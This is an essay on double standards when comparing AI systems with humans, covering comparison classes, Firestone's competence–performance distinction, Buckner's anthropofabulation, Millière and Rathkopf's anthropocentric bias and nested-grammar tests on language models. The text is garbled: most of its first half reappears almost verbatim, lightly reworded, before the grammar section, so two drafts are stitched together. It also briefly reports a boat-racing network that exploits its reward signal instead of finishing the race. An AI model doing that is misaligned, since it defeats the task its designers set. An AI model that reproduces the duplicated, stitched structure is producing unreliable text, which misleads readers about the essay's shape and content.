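# Double standards and human comparison classes in judging AI understanding and honesty

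## What a double standard is and which humans can set the standard

People judge artificial intelligence largely by comparison with themselves. When researchers, journalists or users say that an AI system does not understand a text, cannot report on its own workings or is not honest, they usually have in mind a human who does understand, can report and is honest. They seldom say which human they mean, and it is even rarer for anyone to have given that person the same test. Only some of these judgements hold up when someone examines the humans as closely as the AI systems.

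Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Suppose a user asks a model why it gave a certain answer, the model supplies a tidy reason, and researchers then show that something else produced the answer. People are often quick to conclude that the model made up its reasons and so cannot introspect, meaning that it cannot report its own internal states by any access that an outside observer lacks. This conclusion depends on the usually unstated premise that a being able to introspect would not make up its reasons. People are the only beings widely agreed to introspect, so the premise is a claim about people, and psychologists can test it.

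If people turn out to invent reasons too, the argument that a model cannot introspect because it invents reasons fails as it stands, since the same evidence would show that people cannot introspect either. But the shared failure does not show that the model can introspect, so its ability remains an open question.

A double standard means applying a stricter or laxer test to machines than to people without a reason that justifies the difference. A critic who wants a complete causal account from a model, but accepts a colleague's explanation on trust, may be too strict. A user who takes a chatbot's fluent description of its feelings as testimony may be too lax. A stricter test for machines can be justified, for instance because one flaw in a model repeats across millions of conversations.

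The complaint that machines are tested unfairly is nearly as old as the computer. On 20 February 1947, the mathematician Alan Turing spoke to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing objected to the idea that a thinking machine must never err. He said that "fair play must be given to the machine" (quoted in Kube-Dojo's *The Imitation Game*) and that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

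Three years later Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The format removes handicaps unrelated to thinking. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In a sample exchange, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing planted the error, it fits the game, because a machine that is too quick and too accurate gives itself away. The game measures how closely a machine resembles people, which is only one possible purpose of comparing the two.

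### Five comparison classes

A comparison class is the group of humans, real or idealized, against which someone judges a system's performance. Five are common in arguments about AI, and the choice among them can greatly affect the judgment. Suppose a housing charity tests a system on 100 tenancy agreements. For each one, the system has to decide whether the landlord may raise the rent before the term ends, and it gets 88 right. The charity then gives the same task to several groups of people.

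| Comparison class | In the example | Correct out of 100 | Verdict on a system scoring 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal reasoner | A reader who never errs | 100 | Falls short |
| The best experts | Leading property lawyers | 97 | Falls short |
| Trained professionals | Qualified housing advisers | 91 | Falls slightly short |
| A representative sample of adults | People drawn at random from the population | 64 | Far ahead |
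| The person the system would replace | The volunteer on the evening desk | 79 | Ahead |

The system is the same in every row. Someone thinking of the first row can say that it does not really understand contracts, though by that measure the lawyers do not either. Someone thinking of the fourth can say that it understands contracts better than people do. A random sample is the right comparison for claims about what people in general can do, and the volunteer is the right one for the charity's own decision. The ideal reasoner is useful for supplying the answer key, but it is a mistake to treat that key as a description of a person.

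Arguments also go wrong when they switch comparison classes partway through. For example, an enthusiast might see the system beat the random sample of people and claim that it reads contracts like a lawyer. This is the same mistake the critic makes, but in the system's favour.

The same problem arises in the long dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses this dispute in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). If the test is whether animals do as well as six-month-old babies, who have little of this ability, animals will almost certainly share it, but if the comparison is with twenty-year-olds, the ability becomes uniquely human. Buckner doubts that any general rule can fix the age, and suggests looking at ages before people have had much learning and culture that an animal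 could not have had.

### Competence and performance

Whichever group sets the standard, a score records behaviour on one test under one set of conditions. Linguists and psychologists therefore use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the capacity a system has, and performance, what it shows on a particular test. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, by contrast, does not know the language.

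In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected a precaution that developmental psychologists routinely take. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance about falling objects. So psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which an object either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, and the infants stared longer at the floating one. This test, which did not depend on motor skill, revealed an expectation that unsupported objects fall, which the babies' everyday behaviour had hidden.

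A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to talk, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it became much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for human language.

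Firestone draws three practical rules from research on image-recognition networks.

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny alterations to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers required the alterations to work through a simulated retina, the altered cat began to look like a dog to people too, at least in a brief glimpse.
- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label some meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these". People restricted to labels of the same sort agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
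- Fit the task to each party. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline only gradually, until another team chose the patches to suit the network and found the same sharp drop.

One difference between people and networks remained even when the test was fair. People can easily judge whether two simple shapes are the same or different. On one problem of this kind they needed six examples, while the best network in the study was still not significantly above chance after a million. Both had the same answer options, and the researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. Firestone accepts this as a real gap between people and those networks, but they were image classifiers from about 2018, so the result doesn't establish anything about later systems. It does show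 that a network can still do badly on a fair test. Firestone also points out that a scheme for rating how "brain-like" networks are would almost certainly give a small child a low mark for behaviour, even though the child has a human brain.

Performance can be better or worse than competence would suggest. A student may do well by cheating, or know the material and do badly because of panic. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people, whereas language model researchers worry almost exclusively about good performance without competence. These researchers look hard for tricks behind a model's successes but tend to assume that its failures show a lack of competence. This may be justified in a given case, such as when there is evidence that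 the test questions were in the training text, but as a general habit it is a double standard in method. The reverse habit, in which a developer credits every success to the model and blames every failure on the wording of the question, is no better.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Our housing charity has little use for an ability that appears only under laboratory conditions, so it cares about performance. Somebody checking a model for dangerous abilities cares about competence, because a capacity that the test failed to bring out may still appear when a different user asks in a different way, so underrating a machine can be unsafe as well as unfair.

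### An inflated picture of people

Unequal test conditions are easier to overlook when one already believes that people need no help. Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human performance. The bias combines defining a psychological term by the human level of an ability with exaggerating that level. Buckner marks these levels with plus signs, one for typical human performance and two for the highest range. Requiring one plus may be defensible, depending on the ability and the purpose, but requiring two for "genuine" memory or theory of mind would exclude much of what people do all day. Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic about chimpanzee theory of mind, required an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations, but conceded that people do not rely on it in most everyday dealings.

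The idea comes from comparative psychology, the study of minds across species. Buckner draws on a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch to list comparisons in which children sat on a parent's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. In others, experimenters tested children with members of their own species but chimpanzees with members of another. Boesch's *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007) makes the broader objection that most claims of human uniqueness rest on comparing white middle-class Westerners with captive apes.

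Tomasello and Call, two researchers in that field, disputed the charge in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*. They replied that experimenters control for most of these threats, that there is no evidence of captive apes having fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may even have more. Their reply weakens the chimpanzee studies as proof of widespread unfairness, but it doesn't dispute the methodological demand, since Boesch and Buckner want experimenters to control for differences in conditions. There is also some direct evidence that background matters. Chimpanzees in a well-known 1996 study failed a set of theory-of-mind tasks, while other chimpanzees in a 2008 study passed some of the same tasks. The later team suspected that longer experience of working with people made the difference.

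Buckner's remedy draws on David Hume, who complained that philosophers explained the mind by assuming a refinement of thought beyond animals, children and ordinary people. Buckner's rule is to use criteria that are fair to both humans and nonhumans, to be equally sceptical about both, and to set the bar at typical rather than exceptional human performance. A nonhuman may still fail a test that follows this rule. Buckner adds that anthropofabulation sometimes reaches the right answer, but without adequate evidence.

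Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, extends the argument to neural networks and answers four complaints about them: that they need too much data, that odd images fool them, that nobody can see how they decide, and that they exploit the reward signal used in training instead of solving the problem. For example, one network trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonus points without finishing the race. Buckner compares it to human players of *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned them a little experience. We blame the designers for getting the rewards wrong rather than inferring that the players have no real grasp of the game. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that such behaviour proves an alien kind of learning, but it doesn't solve the practical problem that the boat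 never finishes the race.

The complaint about opacity also applies to the model that made up its reasons. Buckner argues that this complaint confuses what caused a decision with whether the decision was correct and what would justify it. A good deal of psychological research suggests that people's stated justifications do not always report the causes of their actions, contrary to the common assumption that people can look inward and see why they acted. In some patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows the instruction to get up and walk only to the right half, the patient gets up. When asked why, the patient answers from the left half, which handles most language and never saw the instruction, and says something like "I wanted to get a Coke from the kitchen." Healthy people will also defend choices they never made when an experimenter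 has secretly switched the options. Buckner concludes that, in a fair comparison, networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds lack.

The evidence shows that people can give sincere, fluent and false accounts of their reasons, which refutes the premise that an introspecting being never would. It does not show how often they do so in ordinary life, and split-brain patients are a poor guide to the frequency. Buckner allows that people who think aloud during a task can give useful information about what they are attending to. The 2021 paper also sets linguistic behaviour aside, so applying its argument to a chatbot's explanations needs separate evidence. Buckner also grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. The claim is about fair comparison, which is a narrower matter than what to require of a system before trusting it.

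### The human yardstick

Anthropofabulation sets the standard too high by overrating human abilities. Millière and Rathkopf describe two other ways of underrating a language model, which can occur even when we judge human abilities accurately. Both are forms of what they call anthropocentric bias, which means judging a system by human standards without justifying those standards, or dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours.

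They first name auxiliary oversight, the assumption that when a model fails a test of some ability, it must lack the ability. An auxiliary factor is anything a test demands or imposes that is not part of the ability being tested. An animal may fail to remove a mark it sees on itself in a mirror because it does not care about the mark. A student may fail to do a sum in their head but solve it at once on paper. For language models, the obvious cases are extra demands in the task itself. In some experiments on nested grammar, for example, models lacked the instructions and practice that human subjects had received.

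The amount of computation a model can use before answering also matters. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. It had to identify what was too big in a sentence about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Stopping it early would have made this look like a failure of common sense. Their remaining case is interference between processes inside a network. A network may have learned a general method for a type of addition and still get new sums wrong because previously memorised answers interfere, until further training removes them.

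With enough ingenuity, one could blame any failure on some auxiliary factor, so this explanation should count only if the factor actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability in question. Researchers can check the first condition by changing the factor and testing again, or by examining the network's internal workings. The second is harder to check because it depends on how one defines the ability.

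The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's performance because the model uses a different process from people, even when it does as well as they do or better. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds correctly by a general method unlike the human one. That model can add, whereas a model that only looks up sums in an enormous memorised table cannot, because it has no way to work out a sum outside the table. Whether a model can add depends on how general and flexible its method is, not on how closely the method resembles human arithmetic.

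The opposite error is anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to a system without sufficient evidence. Millière and Rathkopf think that the wish to avoid this error, which is reasonable, explains much of the bias in the other direction. Buckner reports an experiment in which a system played the arcade game *Frogger* and justified its moves in phrases that researchers had collected from human players. The phrases had no direct causal link to the features behind the moves, yet people preferred them to more accurate accounts, and the more accurate an account was, the less they liked it. People can therefore trust an explanation too much because it sounds human. Correcting this requires evidence about the particular system, because a stricter standard for all machines would only replace one bias with another.

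Millière and Rathkopf anticipate the objection that humans are the only available yardstick, since they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but argue that it need not require models to match them. Researchers can use the human case to decide what to look for first. As they learn how models work, they may have to revise their categories, perhaps ending with some that fit no human ability. Whether a model has a given ability should also remain a question for evidence. If the definition of the ability includes being made of neurons, no experiment on a computer could find it.

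I find this persuasive for addition, where anyone can check the answer without knowing how a person would have reached it.

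## What a double standard is and which humans can set the standard

People judge artificial intelligence largely by comparison with themselves. When researchers, journalists or users say that an AI system does not understand a text, cannot report on its own workings or is not honest, they usually have in mind a human who meets those standards. They seldom say which human they mean, and often nobody has given that person the same test. Only some of these judgements hold up when someone examines the human as closely as the AI system.

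Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Suppose a user asks a model why it gave a certain answer, the model gives a tidy reason, and researchers then show that something else produced the answer. A common conclusion is that the model made up its reason and therefore cannot introspect, meaning that it cannot report its own internal states through any access that an outside observer lacks. This conclusion depends on the usually unstated premise that a being able to introspect would not make up its reasons. People are the only beings that nearly everyone agrees can introspect, so the premise is a claim about people, and psychologists can test it.

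If people also invent reasons, the argument that a model cannot introspect because it invents reasons fails as it stands, since the same evidence would show that people cannot introspect either. This would leave open whether the model can introspect, and the shared failure should not be counted as evidence that it can.

A double standard means applying a stricter or laxer test to machines than to people without a good reason. A critic may be too strict if they demand a complete causal account from a model but accept a colleague's explanation on trust. Taking a chatbot's fluent description of its feelings as testimony may be too lax. There can be good reasons to ask more of a machine, for instance that one flaw repeats across millions of conversations, and a stricter test is then not a double standard.

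The complaint that machines are tested unfairly is nearly as old as the computer. On 20 February 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing spoke to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing objected to the idea that a thinking machine must never err, and said that "fair play must be given to the machine" (quoted in Kube-Dojo's *The Imitation Game*). Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes* also quotes him as saying, "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

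Three years later Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The format removes handicaps unrelated to thinking. Turing wrote that a machine should not be marked down for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. In a specimen exchange, the witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Whether or not Turing planted the error, it fits the game, because an interrogator could identify a machine that was too quick and too accurate. The game measures how closely a machine resembles people, which is only one possible purpose of comparing them.

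### Five comparison classes

A comparison class is the group of humans, real or idealized, against which someone judges a system's performance. Five comparison classes come up often in arguments about AI, and an example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a housing charity tests a system that reads tenancy agreements. For each of 100 agreements, the system has to say whether the landlord may raise the rent before the term ends, and it gets 88 right. The charity then compares that score with what various people would get on the same task.

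| Comparison class | In the example | Correct out of 100 | Verdict on a system scoring 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ideal reasoner | A reader who never errs | 100 | Falls short |
| The best experts | Leading property lawyers | 97 | Falls short |
| Trained professionals | Qualified housing advisers | 91 | Falls slightly short |
| A representative sample of adults | People drawn at random from the population | 64 | Far ahead |
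| The person the system would replace | The volunteer on the evening desk | 79 | Ahead |

The system is the same in every row. Someone who compares it with the ideal reasoner can say that it does not really understand contracts, though by that measure the lawyers do not either. Someone who compares it with the random sample can say that it understands them better than people do. A random sample is the right group for claims about what people in general can do, and the volunteer is the right comparison for the charity's own decision. The ideal reasoner is useful for supplying the answer key, but it is a mistake to treat the answer key as a description of a person.

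Arguments also go wrong when they switch comparison classes partway through. An enthusiast who sees the system beat the random sample of people and concludes that it reads contracts like a lawyer has made this error in the system's favour.

The same choice affects real disputes, such as the long one over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. The philosopher Cameron Buckner examines this dispute in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum* (2013). If the test is whether animals do as well as six-month-old humans, they will almost certainly share the ability, since babies that young have little of it, but if the comparison is with twenty-year-olds, the ability becomes uniquely human. Buckner doubts that any general rule can set the age, and suggests looking at ages before people have had much learning and culture that an animal could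 not have had.

### Competence and performance

Whichever group sets the standard, a score records behaviour on one test under one set of conditions. Linguists and psychologists therefore follow Noam Chomsky in distinguishing competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it shows on a particular test. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. An English speaker's failure to follow Mandarin, however, does reflect missing knowledge.

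The psychologist Chaz Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that people who compare humans with machines have neglected to distinguish what a subject knows from how it performs, as developmental psychologists routinely do. Babies drop their favourite toys without apparent concern for gravity, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of how objects fall. So psychologists showed infants a puppet show in which an object either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, and the infants stared longer at the floating one. This test, which did not depend on motor skill, revealed an expectation that unsupported objects fall, which the babies' everyday behaviour had hidden.

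A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to talk, but this may be because they have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Researchers therefore placed a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was much safer to conclude that the capacity was missing.

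Firestone draws three practical rules from research on image-recognition networks.

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny alterations to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers required the alterations to work through a simulated retina, the altered cat began to look like a dog to people too, at least in a brief glimpse.
- Give people the machine's limits. Networks label some meaningless patterns as, say, a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list and cannot answer "none of these". When people had to choose from the same sort of list, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
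- Fit the task to each party. People recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks seemed to decline only gradually, until another team chose the patches to suit the network and found the same sharp drop.

One difference between people and networks remained even when both had the same answer options and the researchers had ruled out sharpness of vision as the cause. People find it trivial to judge whether two simple shapes are the same. On one such problem they needed six examples, while the best network in the study was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real gap between people and those networks, but they were image classifiers from about 2018, so the result doesn't show whether later systems have the same gap. Firestone also points out that a scheme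 which rates networks on how "brain-like" they are would almost certainly give a small child a low mark for behaviour, even though the child has a human brain.

A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail it despite being competent by panicking. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that psychologists allow for both possibilities when they study people, whereas researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about undeserved success. These researchers look hard for tricks when a model passes but tend to take its failures at face value. This may be justified in a given case, for example if there is evidence that the test questions were in the training text, but as a general habit it is a double standard in method. A developer who credits every success to the model and blames every failure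 on the wording of the question also applies a double standard.

Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. The housing charity has little use for an ability that appears only under ideal conditions, so it cares about performance. Somebody checking a model for dangerous abilities cares about competence, because an ability that the test failed to bring out may still appear when another user asks differently. Underrating a model can therefore create a safety risk, as well as being unfair.

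### An inflated picture of people

Unequal test conditions are easier to overlook when one already believes that people need no help. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human performance. People with this bias define a psychological term by the human level of the ability, then exaggerate that level. Buckner uses one plus sign for typical human performance and two for the highest range. Requiring typical performance may be defensible, depending on the ability and the purpose, but requiring the highest range for "genuine" memory or "genuine" theory of mind would exclude much of what people do all day. Daniel Povinelli, a leading sceptic about chimpanzee theory of mind, required an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations, but conceded that people do not rely on it in most of their everyday dealings.

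The idea comes from comparative psychology, the study of minds across species. Buckner, drawing on a review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, lists comparisons between children and chimpanzees that were tested under different conditions. In some, the children sat on a parent's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. In others, the children dealt with their own species and the chimpanzees with another. In *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), Boesch objected more broadly that most claims of human uniqueness rest on comparing white middle-class Westerners with captive apes.

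Tomasello and Call, who work in that field, rejected the charge in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*. They replied that experimenters control for most of these threats, that no evidence shows captive apes to have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones, and that none shows Western middle-class children to differ from others in basic skills at very early ages. Their reply weakens the chimpanzee studies as proof of widespread unfairness, but it doesn't counter the methodological demand, since Boesch and Buckner want experimenters to control for differences in conditions. Buckner also cites two studies in which background seems to have mattered. Chimpanzees failed a range of theory-of-mind tasks in a 1996 study, but another team's chimpanzees passed some of the same tasks in 2008. The 2008 researchers suspected that longer experience of working with people made the difference.

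Buckner's remedy borrows from David Hume, who complained that philosophers explained the mind by a refinement of thought beyond not only animals but also children and ordinary people. Buckner draws from this the rule that we should judge humans and nonhumans by criteria that can fairly be applied to both, be equally sceptical about both, and set the bar at typical rather than exceptional performance. A nonhuman can still fail under this rule. Buckner adds that anthropofabulation sometimes reaches the right answer, but without adequate evidence.

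Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, applies the argument to neural networks and answers four complaints about them: that they need too much data, that odd images fool them, that nobody can see how they decide, and that they exploit the reward signal in their training instead of solving the problem. As an example of the last complaint, one network learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonus points, without finishing the race. Buckner compares it to human players of *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned them a little experience. People usually conclude that the designers got the rewards wrong, not that the players have no real grasp of the game. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that such behaviour proves an alien kind of learning, but the network still fails at the task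 it was meant to do.

Buckner separates two questions that the complaint about opacity confuses: what caused a decision and what would justify it. A good deal of psychology suggests that people, like the model that made up its reasons, can give justifications that don't report the cause of their actions, although common sense assumes they can look inward and see why they acted. In some patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter shows the instruction to get up and walk to the right half alone, the patient gets up. Asked why, the patient answers from the left half, which handles most language and never saw the instruction, with something like wanting to fetch a Coke from the kitchen. Healthy people will also defend choices they never made when an experimenter has secretly switched the options. Buckner concludes that, on a fair comparison,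 networks have no fundamental interpretability problem that human minds lack.

The evidence shows that people can give sincere, fluent and false accounts of their reasons, which refutes the premise that an introspecting being never would. It does not show how often they do so in ordinary life, and split-brain patients are a poor guide to the frequency. Buckner allows that people who think aloud during a task can give useful information about what they are attending to. The 2021 paper also sets linguistic behaviour aside, so applying its argument to a chatbot's explanations requires further evidence. Buckner grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. The claim is only about fair comparison, which is a narrower question than what to require of a system before trusting it.

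### The human yardstick

Anthropofabulation concerns how high the standard is set. Millière and Rathkopf describe two other ways of underrating a language model, which can occur even when we see people accurately. One is judging a system by human standards without justifying those standards, and the other is dismissing an ability because it works differently from ours. They count both as anthropocentric bias.

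Auxiliary oversight is their name for the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack the ability. An auxiliary factor is anything a test demands or imposes that is not part of the ability being tested. An animal may see a mark on itself in a mirror and fail to remove it because it does not care about the mark. A student may get a sum wrong in their head but solve it at once on paper. A language model may fail because of how the test is set up, as when experimenters gave people instructions and practice before a test of nested grammar but gave the models neither.

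The amount of computation a model can use before answering also affects its performance. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Anyone who had stopped it early would have recorded a failure of common sense. Processes inside a network can also interfere with one another. A network may have learned a general method for a type of addition and still get new sums wrong because answers it memorised earlier interfere, until further training removes them.

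An ingenious defender could excuse any failure by blaming it on some auxiliary factor. Millière and Rathkopf's account limits this by requiring that the factor actually lower performance and that it be separate from the ability in question. Researchers can check whether a factor lowers performance by changing it and testing again, or by examining the network's internal workings. Whether the factor is separate is harder to settle, because that depends on what one takes the ability to be.

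A critic shows mechanistic chauvinism when a model does as well as people or better, but the critic dismisses the result because the model reached it by a different process. Millière and Rathkopf ask the reader to imagine a model that adds correctly by a general method unlike the human one. That model can add, whereas a model that only looks up sums in an enormous memorised table cannot, because it has nothing to apply to a sum outside the table. The relevant difference is how general and flexible each method is, not how closely it resembles human arithmetic.

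The opposite error is anthropomorphism, attributing human qualities to a system without sufficient evidence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that much of the bias in the other direction comes from a wish to avoid this error, which they consider reasonable. Buckner describes an experiment in which a system played the video game *Frogger* and justified its moves using explanations collected from human players. The justifications had no direct causal link to the features that determined the moves. People still preferred them to more accurate accounts, and the more accurate an account was, the less they liked it. People can therefore trust an explanation too much because it sounds human. Correcting this requires evidence about the particular system, because raising the standard for all machines would replace this bias with the opposite one.

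Millière and Rathkopf anticipate the objection that humans are the only possible standard, since they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. They agree that research has to start from human abilities, but argue that this starting point need not become a requirement. Researchers can use the human case to decide what to look for first. As they learn how models work, they may have to revise their categories, perhaps ending with some that fit no human ability. Evidence should also decide whether a model has a given ability, so the definition of that ability shouldn't include being made of neurons, which would rule out computers before any experiment.

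This reply is most persuasive for abilities like addition, where anyone can check the answer without knowing how a person would have reached it. It is less persuasive for introspection and honesty, because how an answer comes about is part of what those words mean. A model that correctly predicts its own behaviour from general knowledge about language models has not introspected, and neither has a person who explains a choice by what people usually prefer. Requiring that an answer come about in the right way is not chauvinism, provided that the requirement concerns the link between a report and the state it describes, and applies to people too.

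## Grammar and analogy tests with matched conditions

Whether a verb agrees with its subject is nearly as easy to check as a sum, so grammar is a good place to see what happens to a comparison between people and models when researchers even out the conditions. The best-known dispute concerns sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...", an example from Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*

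### Verbs in nested clauses

Both subjects in the sentence come before either verb. "Keys" goes with "are", while "man", inside the nested clause, goes with "holds". A reader who loses track may match the inner verb to the plural "keys" and accept "hold" instead. Many linguists treat the ability to put clauses inside clauses as a hallmark of human language, so a model that could not follow nested clauses would seem to lack something basic.

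The human results came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020). Sixty-one Italian psychology students each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and reported any violation they noticed. A third of the sentences had a verb in the wrong number. In the hardest long nested sentences, the students caught a wrong inner verb only marginally more often than chance. The language model in the study was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word and carries a running memory of it. It preferred the wrong form of the inner verb more than half the time.

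In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues gave the task to transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. English models such as GPT-2 made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", in the short version, "The keys that the man holds are ...". They did worse than chance on that verb when a three-word phrase after "man" placed it between two plurals, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets holds". The team concluded that transformers handle syntax in a more brittle way than people do.

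Andrew Lampinen noticed that the students and the models had taken the test under different conditions. The students had instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. The practice sentences included the nested structures being tested. The models received only the test sentence. Lampinen therefore repeated the test on two versions of a model called Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns), and put a few example sentences in the prompt. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both models' results significantly.

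| Who took the test | Help beforehand | Errors on the inner verb, hardest long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian students | Instructions, 80 practice sentences, constant feedback | Below 50%, but only marginally better than chance |
| GPT-2 models | None | Above 50% |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Two examples | No more than the students |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Two examples | Fewer than the students on almost all nested structures |

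Chinchilla's improvement over GPT-2 may be due to the examples it was given rather than its much larger size. Millière (2024) reports in *Language Models as Models of Language* that GPT-3, which is larger still, also failed to beat chance in this condition without examples. Lampinen's reanalysis of the Italian students' answers supports the same reading. Even after practice, the students seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, so if the experiment had stopped there, someone could have concluded that they lack recursive grammar.

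The retest did not make the conditions identical. The students read Italian, while the main 2022 results for transformers were in English. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second and could not look back, whereas a transformer can use every earlier word when it reaches the verb. Errors were also defined differently. A student made an error by failing to report a violation, and a model made one by giving the wrong verb form a higher probability. A student who tended to accept sentences would miss violations for reasons unrelated to grammar, but that tendency cannot affect a choice between "hold" and "holds". The retest is therefore good evidence against the 2022 conclusion, but much weaker evidence that models have better grammar than people.

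### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and so to whole sentences, so researchers can test its grammar without asking it anything. Hu and Frank (2024), whose study Millière and Rathkopf discuss, compared this method with asking the model directly. They asked models which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and told them to answer 1 or 2. They also checked which sentence had the higher probability. The probabilities gave different and often better results. To answer the question, a model has to interpret "better English sentence" and connect its preference to a numeral, and neither skill is part of making verbs agree. Hu and Frank therefore counted the question as an auxiliary demand.

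Millière reviews another dispute in which the choice of method made a large difference. Dentella and colleagues (2023) asked three versions of GPT-3 directly whether sentences were grammatically correct. Unlike the human controls, the models had low accuracy, gave unstable answers and leaned towards "yes". Hu and colleagues (2024) then arranged the same sentences in pairs that differed in one feature and compared the probabilities the models assigned to them. By this measure, the models scored at or near the maximum on most of the grammatical phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, the kind of nesting in the keys sentence, on which people were also near chance.

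Dentella's group and others objected that nobody can take an equivalent measurement from a person. They also argued that grammaticality is absolute, so preferring one sentence to another is not the same as judging that one of them breaks a rule. Millière replies that the preference still shows what a model is sensitive to. The objection weakens claims that models match people, because the people in these studies answered a question and the models did not. It is less effective against the narrower claim that a model registers the difference between "has" and "have". But a preference that doesn't show up in a chatbot's answers is of little use to someone who wants the chatbot to correct an essay.

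Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* shows how the mismatch can also work against a model. Wang collected acceptability judgements from native speakers but measured surprisal, a score for how improbable the words are, in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Both models separated grammatical from ungrammatical nested sentences, but they did not reproduce people's categorical judgements. Surprisal is a continuous score that gives a categorical judgement only when someone chooses a cut-off, so some of the difference may come from the measure.

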